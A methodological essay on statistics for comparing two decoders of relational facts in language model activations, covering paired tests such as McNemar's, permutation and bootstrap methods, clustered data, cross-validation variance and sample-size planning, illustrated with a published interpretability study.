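A lexical baseline or an untrained network provides a second accuracy on the same facts. Testing each accuracy against chance doesn't show whether one decoder is better than the other, because neither test uses the difference between them. With eight relations and 80 test facts, a decoder needs 16 correct answers to be significantly above chance. If the direction decoder gets 16 right and the baseline gets 15, only the direction decoder is significantly above chance, although they differ by one fact.

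Separate confidence intervals have a similar weakness. Suppose the direction decoder gets 70 of 100 facts right and the baseline gets 60. Their intervals overlap, but the lead may still be convincing, depending on how many facts only one of them gets right. If the direction decoder gets every fact the baseline gets, plus ten more, an exact paired test gives p = 0.002. If it gains 30 facts and loses 20, the accuracies are still 70% and 60%, but p = 0.20.

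### Counting disagreements

A paired test therefore starts from a table of which facts each decoder gets right. Here is an invented example with 40 test facts:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction right | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Direction wrong | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The decoding advantage is 26/40 − 17/40, or 22.5 points. The 14 facts that both decoders get right count towards both accuracies and cancel. With x for the facts that only the direction decoder gets right and y for those that only the baseline gets right,

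advantage = (x − y) / n = (12 − 3) / 40.

If the decoders are equally accurate on the population of facts, a disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. Given x + y disagreements, x then behaves like the number of heads in x + y coin tosses, with mean (x + y)/2 and variance (x + y)/4. Subtracting the mean from x and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (x − y) / √(x + y).

This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. In the example z is 9/√15 = 2.32, and the two-sided p-value is 0.020. With so few disagreements it is safer to count coin tosses directly:

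p = 2 × Σ C(x + y, i) / 2ˣ⁺ʸ, summed from i = 0 to the smaller of x and y.

The sum runs over 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads in 15 tosses, so p is 2 × 576/32,768 = 0.035. The mid-p version, a compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split once, which gives 0.021.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) cites Dietterich's 1998 finding that McNemar's test is preferable to the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions. The ordinary test assumes the two accuracies come from separate sets of facts, so it doesn't account for the tendency of both decoders to fail on the same hard facts.

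Advice on which version to use varies a little. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) recommends the normal approximation only when there are at least 25 disagreements. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses mid-p because the exact test often misses real differences in small samples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated comparisons with 500 test items each, and every version had a false positive rate within about a percentage point of 5 per cent. The exact test detected a real difference slightly less often than the normal approximation and mid-p (a median of 76 per cent of the time, against 79). When the versions disagree about significance, the evidence is usually borderline. For example, Kotawala compared two language models that scored 0.46 points apart on a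 benchmark of 10,042 questions, and got p = 0.049 from the normal approximation and 0.054 from the exact test.

### Swapping results within a fact

The paired permutation test gives the same answer by shuffling. For each fact, the researcher tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the results of the direction decoder and the baseline. If the decoders are equally good, their results on each fact are exchangeable, so the swapped data are as likely as the real data. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution for the advantage, and the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), as for shuffled labels.

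The shuffle keeps each fact's two results paired, with one in each half. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) applies the test to translation systems in the same way, putting exactly one translation of every sentence in each half. Pooling all the results and reassigning them at random would break the pairing.

Swapping the two decoders' predictions on an example doesn't change the accuracy difference if both are right or both are wrong. If only one is right, the example contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability, as in the exact McNemar test, so plain accuracy doesn't require simulation. Permutation is useful for balanced accuracy or macro F1, where the researcher swaps the predicted labels and recomputes the score. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) shows how to calculate some of these p-values exactly.

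The paired test holds both decoders fixed and leaves the relation labels unchanged, unlike the shuffled-label test of a single decoder. A researcher needs the paired test to claim that one decoder outperforms the other.

### The paired bootstrap

A p-value doesn't say how large the advantage might be in other samples of facts. The bootstrap estimates this by treating the test set as a stand-in for the population:

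1. For every test fact, record whether each decoder is right.
2. Draw n facts from the n test facts with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Both decoders' results stay with the fact.
3. Compute both accuracies on this draw and keep the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

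In the example, each draw is a gain with probability 12/40, a loss with probability 3/40 and a tie otherwise. The interval runs from 5 to 40 points, which suggests that the direction decoder is better, but forty facts are too few to tell whether its lead is small or large.

The resampled differences centre on the observed 22.5 points because resampling preserves the advantage. About half of them exceed 22.5 points even when the true advantage is zero, so this share is not a p-value. The permutation test treats the decoders as interchangeable, which removes the advantage and centres the differences on zero. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes permutation, which tests the null hypothesis directly, from the bootstrap, which tests it indirectly through the variance.

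To turn the bootstrap into a test, the researcher has to move its distribution to where the null hypothesis puts it. If d is the observed advantage and d* a resampled one, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of resamples with |d* − d| ≥ |d|) / (B + 1).

In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) give the same rule for regression coefficients, but also divide each difference d* − d by its own standard error. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI email agents, uses a shortcut that doubles the share of resampled differences on whichever side of zero has fewer. The two calculations agree when the bootstrap distribution is roughly symmetric.

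Both give about 0.018 in the example, half the exact test's 0.035. Part of the gap comes from the spread. Swapping gives x − y a standard deviation of √(x + y) = 3.87 facts, while resampling gives

√[(x + y) − (x − y)²/n] = 3.60 facts,

since differences scatter less around 22.5 points than around zero. The rest comes mostly from doubling the tail in the exact test, which moves in coarse steps.

The bootstrap performs worst when the decoders rarely disagree. Suppose two decoders disagree on 5 of 240 facts and the direction decoder wins all five. The exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. No resample can favour the baseline, because it won none of the disagreements, and a resample shows a tie only if it omits all five facts, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time. The bootstrap shortcut gives p = 0.013. *Lost in the Request* warns of this problem and uses the exact test for single-run right-or-wrong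 answers. On one of its data sets, the median comparison had 18 disagreements, and 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than ten.

### The least favourable table for Vicidomini's decoder

Vicidomini reports two accuracies for each model but no table of agreements. The totals still limit what the table can be. If there were 240 test facts, Qwen's write direction got 178 right and the baseline 94, so x − y = 84. The direction decoder was wrong on 62 facts, so y is at most 62 and x at most 146. In general, two decoders with a₁ and a₂ correct answers out of n disagree on at most

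min(a₁ + a₂, 2n − a₁ − a₂)

facts. More disagreement with the same lead means a smaller z, so the table with the most disagreements is the least favourable:

| Overlap between the decoders | Only direction right | Only baseline right | Both right | Neither right | z | 95% interval for the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 84 | 0 | 94 | 62 | 9.2 | 29 to 41 points |
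| As if errors were unrelated | 108 | 24 | 70 | 38 | 7.3 | 27 to 43 points |
| As small as possible | 146 | 62 | 32 | 0 | 5.8 | 24 to 46 points |

Even in the last row, z is 84/√208 = 5.8 and the exact p-value is below one in a hundred million. With 480 facts, z would be at least 8.2. For Llama, the same calculation on 240 facts gives a z of at least 7.0. The advantage is therefore not sampling noise in independent facts, whatever the missing table contains.

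McNemar's test doesn't account for the dependence that cross-validation creates between predictions, but Qwen's result would remain significant unless the true standard error were at least three times the estimate.

The bound works for any baseline whose number of correct answers is known. Against a decoder that recognised only object types, and so got 150 of 240 facts right, Qwen's write direction would have a z of at least 28/√152 = 2.3, which is still significant but no longer overwhelming.

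Reporting how often each method is right when the other is wrong would make the bound unnecessary. Tayebi Arasteh reports both counts when comparing a decoder of evidence grades with the grades in the models' answers. The median number of claims that only the decoder graded correctly was 1,126, and the median that only the model's answer graded correctly was 354. Comparing those two counts would give a z of about 20.

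### When facts are not independent

Facts about continents share a handful of objects and a template, so if the write direction helps with one of them it probably helps with many. Sixty such facts carry less information than sixty unrelated ones. For clusters of m facts, the variance of the advantage grows by the design effect,

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the gains or losses of two facts in the same cluster. A tiny ρ matters if the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, ρ was only 0.036 but the design effect was 31.5, so the questions were worth about 380 independent ones.

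With 30 test facts per relation, a correlation of 0.18 would lower Qwen's worst-case z from 5.8 to 2.3, just short of the 2.36 needed when the variance estimate comes from eight relations. Correlations of this size are plausible. On Llama, Vicidomini found that every relation's truth axis separated true from false manufacturer sentences perfectly, and suspected surface structure in those pairs. If the same structure makes the manufacturer relation easy to decode, it helps with all of that relation's facts at once.

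The totals are enough to check whether the lead depends on any single relation. One relation can contribute at most 30 facts, so leaving out the most helpful one would reduce Llama's lead from 95 facts to no fewer than 65 out of 210, or 31 percentage points. Qwen's lead would be at least 26 points.

They can't show that the advantage is widespread. Qwen's lead of 84 facts requires at least three relations, but three are enough. The direction decoder could be right on all 90 facts of three relations where the baseline is always wrong, one fact worse in four others and two facts worse in the last. This is an extreme case, but it fits the published totals, and methods that treat facts as the unit disagree sharply with methods that treat relations as the unit:

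| Method | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, normal approximation | Fact | 28 to 42 points |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | Relation | 8 to 74 points |
| Jackknife with a t distribution | Relation | −10 to 80 points |
| Swapping results | Relation | p = 0.25 |
| Sign test | Relation | p = 0.73 |

The cluster bootstrap draws eight relations with replacement and includes all of a relation's facts each time it draws that relation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples whole clusters rather than single rows, because a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance, just as a row-level test does. The jackknife leaves out one relation at a time and measures how much the advantage changes. The swapping test exchanges the two decoders' results for all of a relation's facts at once.

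A sign test only counts the relations in which the direction decoder does better. If the direction decoder does better in all eight, the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, which is the lowest possible. If it does better in seven, p is 18/256, or 0.07. The test can therefore reach significance at the 0.05 level only if the same decoder does better in all eight relations, even if more facts are added to each relation. A permutation test that swaps the decoder labels for whole relations has the same minimum p-value, since there are only 256 patterns of swaps, but it also takes the size of each difference into account.

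### Why eight clusters are too few for the bootstrap

In the extreme case, the cluster bootstrap's interval excludes zero even though the direction decoder does worse in five of eight relations. A resample contains about five different relations on average. It comes out negative only if it misses all three favourable ones, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time, just under the 2.5 per cent cutoff.

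Percentile bootstrap intervals also have two general weaknesses. Resampling G equal clusters understates the standard error of an average by a factor of √[(G − 1)/G], or 6 per cent for eight relations. More seriously, the percentiles don't account for the error in estimating the variance from eight numbers. An interval based on the t distribution does, by multiplying the standard error by 2.36 instead of 1.96.

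Simulations show the same problem in a more complicated setting. Li and Wu (2026), in *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders*, estimated treatment effects from clustered data and checked how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value:

| Clusters | Bootstrap standard error | Bias-corrected bootstrap | Jackknife |
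|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 93.6% | 92.4% | 95.0% |

Their estimator is far more complex than a difference between two accuracies, so the percentages don't apply directly here. But their explanation for the ten-cluster results does apply, which is that resampling from so few distinct clusters underestimates the variance between them. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn that no number of clusters guarantees that the usual approximations are safe, because a few large or unusual clusters can make them inaccurate. They suggest plotting the bootstrap distribution, since two peaks often mean that one or two clusters dominate.

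With eight relations, a researcher should publish all eight differences. Readers can then quickly compute the jackknife interval and the swapping test, and see whether one relation accounts for most of the lead. Any inference to other relations still assumes that these eight are a fair sample, but Vicidomini chose the relations with the most unique pairs.

Claims limited to these eight relations can use objects as clusters, since there are more objects than relations. Each minimal pair then belongs to two clusters, one for its true object and one for its false object. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering, which adds the variance computed by true object to the variance computed by false object, then subtracts the variance computed by the combination of both, which would otherwise count twice. The theory is less settled than for one-way clustering, and there are still few clusters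 where the objects are continents, of which there are only seven.

### Resampling test facts and retraining decoders

The procedures so far hold the trained decoders fixed, so the interval describes how the advantage of these two decoders would vary with other test facts. Training on a different sixty pairs per relation would also have moved the centroids, and a claim about the method in general should include that variation. To measure it, the researcher has to resample the training facts and retrain both decoders.

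Doing this carelessly can inflate both accuracies. Suppose that the researcher draws 480 facts with replacement from Vicidomini's 480 pairs and then divides the draw into five folds. Copies of one fact often land in different folds. For a given test fact, the chance of at least one copy among the 384 training draws is

1 − (1 − 1/480)³⁸⁴ = 55%.

A decoder that memorises its training facts correctly labels every test fact that has a copy in the training set, even if the original labels are random. If about 55 per cent of test facts have such copies and there are eight equally likely labels, the decoder would score about 0.55 + 0.45/8 = 61 per cent, although its true accuracy is 12.5 per cent. A nearest-centroid decoder memorises less, but with thousands of coordinates a copy can still pull its own centroid noticeably closer to the test fact. The estimated advantage can be too large or too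 small, depending on which input makes memorising easier.

To avoid the leak, the researcher can assign each original fact to a fold before resampling within the training folds, which keeps all copies of a fact on one side of the split. The researcher can also train on the resample and test only on the facts left out of it. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items in a bootstrap sample?* (2016) describes this second method as the basis of bootstrap accuracy estimates. If facts share objects, the researcher should resample and leave out whole groups of facts with the same object, as in a grouped split.

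### What the .632+ estimator corrects

A resample of n facts contains about 63.2 per cent of the originals, because each fact escapes all n draws with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or roughly 0.368. Sixty facts per relation shrink to about 38 different ones. Decoders trained on fewer distinct facts tend to be worse, so accuracy on the missed facts is too pessimistic. Accuracy on the training facts is too optimistic. The older .632 estimator, which *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2020) sets out for medical prediction models, mixes the two:

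error = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × error on missed facts.

This formula fails for a decoder that memorises its training data. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) cites an example with two classes, random labels and a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case. The training error is 0 and the true error is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.316. With eight relations, the formula would give an accuracy of 45 per cent for a decoder whose true accuracy is at chance, 12.5 per cent.

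Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ estimator shifts weight to the missed facts as overfitting increases. It uses the error γ that the decoder would make if predictions and labels were unrelated, estimated by comparing every prediction with every label. Then

R = (error on missed facts − training error) / (γ − training error),
w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),
error = w × error on missed facts + (1 − w) × training error.

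Without overfitting, R is 0 and the weight w stays at 0.632. In the random-label example, R is 1, w is 1, and the estimate is correct. For a decoder of eight relations with perfect training accuracy and 70 per cent accuracy on missed facts, R is 0.30/0.875 = 0.34 and w is 0.72. The estimated accuracy is 78 per cent; the older formula would give 81 per cent.

The .632+ estimator approximately corrects the bias of a single decoder's accuracy. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items* points out that the right correction depends on how accuracy grows with the number of training facts, which differs between problems. To estimate an advantage, the researcher has to compute .632+ for both decoders on the same resamples, and the corrections may not cancel because one decoder may overfit more than the other. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error*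 (2024) gives an interval for the estimate by rescaling the standard error from the facts each resample leaves out. The interval doesn't account for dependence between facts. If the researcher only wants a fair comparison on a few hundred facts, cross-validation with the same folds for both decoders is easier to explain and hard to improve on.

### Choosing an interval

Percentile intervals are adequate for a difference between two accuracies if there are a few hundred independent facts and plenty of disagreements. The difference is an average, so its bootstrap distribution is nearly symmetric and centred on the observed difference.

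Macro F1 and other nonlinear scores can be skewed or biased. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, BCa for short, adjusts which percentiles to read. It finds the share of resampled values below the observed one and converts this share to a normal score z₀. A second number, a, measures skewness and comes from leaving out one fact at a time. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is then the percentile

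Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / [1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If 46 per cent of the resampled values lie below the observed one and a is 0, z₀ is −0.1, and the interval runs from the 1.5th to the 96.1th percentile. This can't supply information that the data lack. With ten clusters, BCa covered the truth slightly less often than the plain bootstrap in Li and Wu's simulations.

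Resampling fails when there are very few facts. If a decoder labels nine out of nine facts correctly, every resample is also perfect and the interval is 100 to 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, in which both bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time.

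The Wilson interval held up much better. It contains every true accuracy that a normal test wouldn't reject, using the standard deviation implied by that accuracy instead of the observed one:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine correct answers out of nine, the interval runs from 70 to 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian interval does equally well. It first treats all accuracies as equally plausible, so after s correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For nine out of nine, the middle 95 per cent of that distribution runs from 69 to 99.7 per cent.

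Neither formula covers a paired advantage, for which Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of two correlated decoders. Its intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage where those of the other methods fell well short. A simpler alternative adds one imaginary fact to each cell of the two-by-two table, which gives the four cell probabilities a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta to more than two outcomes. For the table with 40 facts, the distribution's parameters are 15, 13, 4 and 12, and the 95 per cent interval for the advantage is about 3 to 37.5 points, a little lower than the bootstrap's 5 to 40.

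Clusters affect these formulas too, because n has to count independent units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reported rates from 670 generated texts without the individual judgements, so it couldn't resample clusters and instead computed Wilson intervals with n = 52, the number of prompts. At a rate of 50 per cent, using 52 rather than 670 widens the interval from about ±4 points to about ±13.

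## Errors that small fact sets cause in reported advantages

Readers can see from a wide confidence interval that an advantage is uncertain, but small fact sets also cause errors that an interval may not show. The advantages that reach significance tend to be too large, and the published error bars sometimes measure the wrong kind of variation.

### Missed and exaggerated advantages

If two decoders disagree on a share d of facts, the advantage measured on n facts has a standard error of about √(d/n). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires an observed advantage of at least 1.96 standard errors. To get one in 80 per cent of studies, the true advantage δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 √(d/n) and solving for n gives

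n = 7.84 d / δ².

If the decoders disagree on 20 per cent of facts, detecting a 10-point advantage takes about 157 facts, and detecting a 5-point advantage takes about 630. Studies with fewer facts usually miss the advantage, and when they do find it, they exaggerate it. For a true advantage of 5 points and d = 0.2, the normal approximation gives:

| Test facts | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant advantage | Average significant advantage |
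|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 17% | 9.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 160 | 29% | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 240 | 41% | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 480 | 69% | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 630 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

If the true advantage is 5 points, a study with 80 facts can reach significance only by overestimating it by chance. A reader who sees only significant results would therefore estimate the advantage at about 12 points.

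Brain imaging studies show signs of this. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, combined several reviews of studies that predict diagnoses or mental states from brain scans and found that smaller studies typically report higher accuracy. Selective publication could explain this, but so could the greater variety of patients and scanners in large studies.

The share d is hard to know in advance. If one decoder were right on 70 per cent of facts and the other on 60, with unrelated errors, they would disagree on 46 per cent, and the test would need about 360 facts. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on 24 per cent, and about 185 facts would be enough. The quick formula in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, makes nearly the same assumption as the first example, but the library also offers a simulation for models that tend to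 fail on the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the correlation between the two sets of results with the paired difference and its standard error, which would also help others plan their studies.

Vicidomini had enough facts for the published comparison, because detecting a 35-point advantage would take only about 55, even with the most disagreement that the totals allow. If the errors were unrelated, detecting Qwen's 12-point advantage over a decoder that recognises only object types would take about 240 facts, which is the smaller of the two likely test set sizes. Detecting a 5-point advantage would take nearly 1,400.

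### What an error bar can vary

The standard error √(d/n) covers only the choice of test facts. A published accuracy also depends on several other choices:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Vicidomini's relation decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Test facts | Resample them or draw new ones | One sample, no error bars |
| Training facts | Retrain on other samples | The same sample of sixty pairs per relation |
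| Random seeds | Change the folds or the decoder's starting values | No spread reported |
| Prompts | Use other templates | One template per relation |
| Relations | Use other relations | The eight with the most unique pairs |
| Models | Repeat the study in other models | Two models |

Repeating the study in a second model tests whether the result is specific to the first, but it doesn't provide a new sample of facts. If the sixty manufacturer pairs happen to be easy, they may be easy for both models.

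Random seeds are the easiest source of error to vary, so papers often report the spread over seeds. In the truth-detection part of the study, Vicidomini ran five cross-validation seeds on 250 pairs and reported AUCs with standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.006. Elsewhere, the paper gives a sampling error of 0.022 for 250 pairs, which is plausible because a standard formula for independent sentences gives 0.020 to 0.023 for AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8.

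The two figures differ because a new seed only reassigns the same 250 pairs to folds. Every pair is still tested once, by a method trained on most of the others, so an unusually easy pair raises the AUC under every seed. If the method's scores did not depend on the folds, the spread over seeds would be zero, even with ten pairs. The sampling error describes how much the AUC would change with 250 other pairs, and the spread over seeds does not measure that.

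For Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the AUC at the peak is 0.868 from what attention adds and 0.848 from what the feed-forward part adds. The difference of 0.020 is about nine times its standard deviation over seeds, but smaller than the sampling error of either AUC. Vicidomini's rule would not call this difference stable, because it also requires a difference of at least 0.03. Both AUCs come from the same pairs, so the error of the difference may be smaller than 0.022, and a bootstrap over pairs would measure it directly.

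*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) calls the variation between fold assignments "split noise". When each fact is tested exactly once, the leading term of the total variance contains no split noise. The spread over seeds therefore becomes an even smaller part of the error as the fact set grows.

Drawing subsamples of one fact set has a similar limitation. Kazei drew 30 balanced subsamples of questions for each comparison, refitted the probes and baselines on each, and reported the lowest and highest advantage. The usual percentile rule for a 95 per cent interval would give the same two values with 30 subsamples, but Kazei calls the result a range and warns that it doesn't measure the uncertainty from sampling questions.

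Error bars in this field often seem to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Why cross-validation error bars are too narrow

Five-fold cross-validation gives five accuracies, which are not independent. Any two of the training sets share three quarters of their facts, and every fact in one test fold is a training fact in the other four rounds. Dividing the accuracies' sample variance, S², by five is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the variance of their average.

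Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the results of one cross-validation run can give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. With n facts in folds of m, the variance of the average error is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the error on one fact, ω is the covariance between errors on two facts in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors on facts in different folds. For 480 facts in five folds, σ² has a weight of 1/480, while γ has a weight of 0.8. At 74 per cent accuracy, a correlation of just 0.0026 between errors in different folds would add as much variance as the whole first term.

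The proof is short once one knows that only estimators built from products of pairs of errors could work. The expected value of such an estimator has the form

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²),

where μ is the average error and the researcher chooses a, b and c. To match the true variance, they have to equal the three weights above, which add up to 1. To remove μ², which isn't part of the variance, they have to add up to 0. They can't do both. Bengio and Grandvalet add that repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve the problem, because the repetitions aren't independent. In their simulations, ignoring the covariances could cause an error about as large as the variance itself.

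Varoquaux measured the error in cross-validated accuracy by simulating two classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75 per cent accuracy, and comparing the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Together with results from real brain scans, the simulations suggest that in about nine studies out of ten, the error would be at most about 15 percentage points either way with 30 samples, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. With 100 samples, binomial sampling variation alone would give 7 points. Error bars computed from the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the validation* adapted the simulation to AUC and also found that cross-validation understates its own error.

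With very small samples, the cross-validated error may be almost useless for judging which trained classifier is good. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with gene measurements from 295 breast cancer patients. In each of 10,000 repetitions, a classifier was trained on a sample of 50 patients. Its error was estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation on that sample, then measured on the remaining 245 patients. The estimated and measured errors were almost unrelated.

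Nadeau and Bengio proposed a simple correction in 2003. It replaces S²/K with

(1/K + n_test/n_train) S²,

where K is the number of folds and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With five folds, the factor in brackets is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.20, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. For instance, if the advantage in five folds is 30, 38, 34, 41 and 32 points, the average is 35 and S² is 20. The uncorrected standard error is 2 points and the corrected one is 3. With the t distribution for five values, the 95 per cent interval widens from 29–41 to 27–43 points.

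The correction matters most when a researcher repeats cross-validation many times. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of 50 paired differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, with an average of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4. The p-value is 0.000055 if the differences are treated as independent and 0.091 after the correction.

Running more splits can't remove this uncertainty, because the corrected factor never falls below n_test/n_train (*Crossing the Validation Crisis*, 2026). Using more folds lowers that ratio, but each fold then has fewer test facts and its accuracy varies more. According to *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), the two effects roughly cancel.

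The correction is only a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio studied repeated random splits, whose test sets can overlap, unlike the test folds in K-fold cross-validation. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) analyses a different kind of cross-validated test. In the simplest case it covers, the correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many. The paper also notes that correcting the variance can't help when the test statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution.

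### The number of relations as a sample size

A claim about relations in general depends on how many relations the study includes, as well as on the number of facts. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true advantage between relations, and s the standard deviation of the gain or loss on one fact within a relation. With R relations and m test facts in each,

standard error = √[τ²/R + s²/(Rm)].

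More facts per relation shrink only the second term. For τ = 15 points and s = 65 points, both invented but plausible, the formula gives:

| Relations | Test facts per relation | Total facts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 6.8 points |
| 8 | 300 | 2,400 | 5.5 points |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 5.0 points |

Spreading the same 240 facts over thirty relations reduces the error more than collecting ten times as many facts about the original eight relations. But if the researcher retrains the decoder to choose among thirty labels, the task also becomes harder, so the two designs don't measure quite the same advantage.

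Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations in which questions belong to tasks of varying difficulty. In small data sets, intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each task its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution, contained it at the stated rate at all sample sizes. Relations could replace tasks in such a model, but with only eight relations, the interval would depend noticeably on the assumption about how much accuracy varies between them.

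The small number of relations was a problem when Vicidomini compared truth axes. Eight relations, with one axis each, give only 28 cosines between pairs of axes. When Vicidomini resampled the sixty pairs per relation in Qwen under six seeds, the cosines from three of the six samples correlated negatively with the original ones (−0.42, −0.26 and −0.21).

The cause was that some axes had the wrong sign. The method finds the axis that separates true from false but must use the data to decide which end is true. When a model knows few of the facts in a relation, that decision is close to random. Flipping one of eight axes reverses the sign of 7 of the 28 cosines, and flipping three reverses 15, more than half. With 33 relations, flipping three axes would reverse only 90 of the 528 cosines. After Vicidomini corrected the signs, the three correlations became 0.46, 0.59 and 0.73.

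More pairs per relation didn't solve this. With 888 pairs for each of the eight relations, the arrangements in Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.233 (p = 0.15). Leaving out country of origin raised the correlation to 0.621 (p = 0.005). Removing a relation after seeing the result isn't a fair test of agreement, but it shows how much one relation in eight can affect the correlation.

The later version of the study measures reliability as the correlation between arrangements from different samples of sentences in the same model. With eight relations it was 0.53. With the larger set it ranged from 0.764 to 0.917 over fourteen models, but Vicidomini had changed several things at once:

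| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 8 | 33, of which 13 to 29 remain after selection |
| Selection | None by truth-detection score | Only relations with an AUC above 0.6 |
| Sentence ending | No full stop | Full stop |
| Signs of the axes | Set separately for each relation | Set jointly for all relations |
| Pairs per relation | 60 or 888 | 60 |

The number of relations can't fully explain the improvement in reliability. Without the selection, the later reliabilities range from 0.586 to 0.871. In OLMo-2-1B, the selection cut the relations from 33 to 13, and reliability rose from 0.586 to 0.905. Dropping relations on which the model performs poorly can evidently help more than having many relations. A researcher could repeatedly draw eight of the 33 relations at random and recompute the reliability, with everything else unchanged, to isolate the effect of their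 number.

The relation decoder doesn't have the same problem with signs, because the order of subtraction fixes the sign of every write direction. But its accuracy also depends on which eight relations it has to distinguish.

### Many analyses of the same facts

Researchers usually try several layers, decoders, models and ways of filtering facts. A permutation test can include a search over layers, but it can't easily include decisions researchers made informally after looking at the results.

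Varoquaux showed how much analysis choices can matter, using brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux inverted the labels in every other session so that real accuracy should be 50 per cent. Across nearly 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing, accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 per cent with all twelve sessions. The best accuracy rose to 57 per cent with six sessions and 71 per cent with four. A researcher with little data who reported only the best combination could have published a strong result from labels with no real signal.

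Reporting the best of several analyses can also inflate a decoding advantage. Suppose the true advantage is zero, its standard error is 5 points, and a researcher tries twenty versions of the analysis. If their results were independent, the largest would average 9.3 points. Versions that use the same facts give similar results, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the largest would average 4.2 points.

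As with the choice of a layer, making every choice inside the training folds removes this bias. In simulations with pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that this procedure, called nested cross-validation, gave chance-level results at all sample sizes. This only works if the code makes all the choices. A researcher who changes the code after seeing the result has used the test facts to make a choice.

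The remedy is to write the analysis plan before computing any test accuracy. The plan should fix the relations, the rule for choosing the layer, the decoder, the baseline, the accuracy measure and the reasons for excluding facts or models. It should also name one main comparison. For the other comparisons, *evalci* corrects for multiple tests across every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might otherwise leave out. Vicidomini wrote down predictions before many of the runs and reported several failed predictions, which makes the successful ones more convincing.

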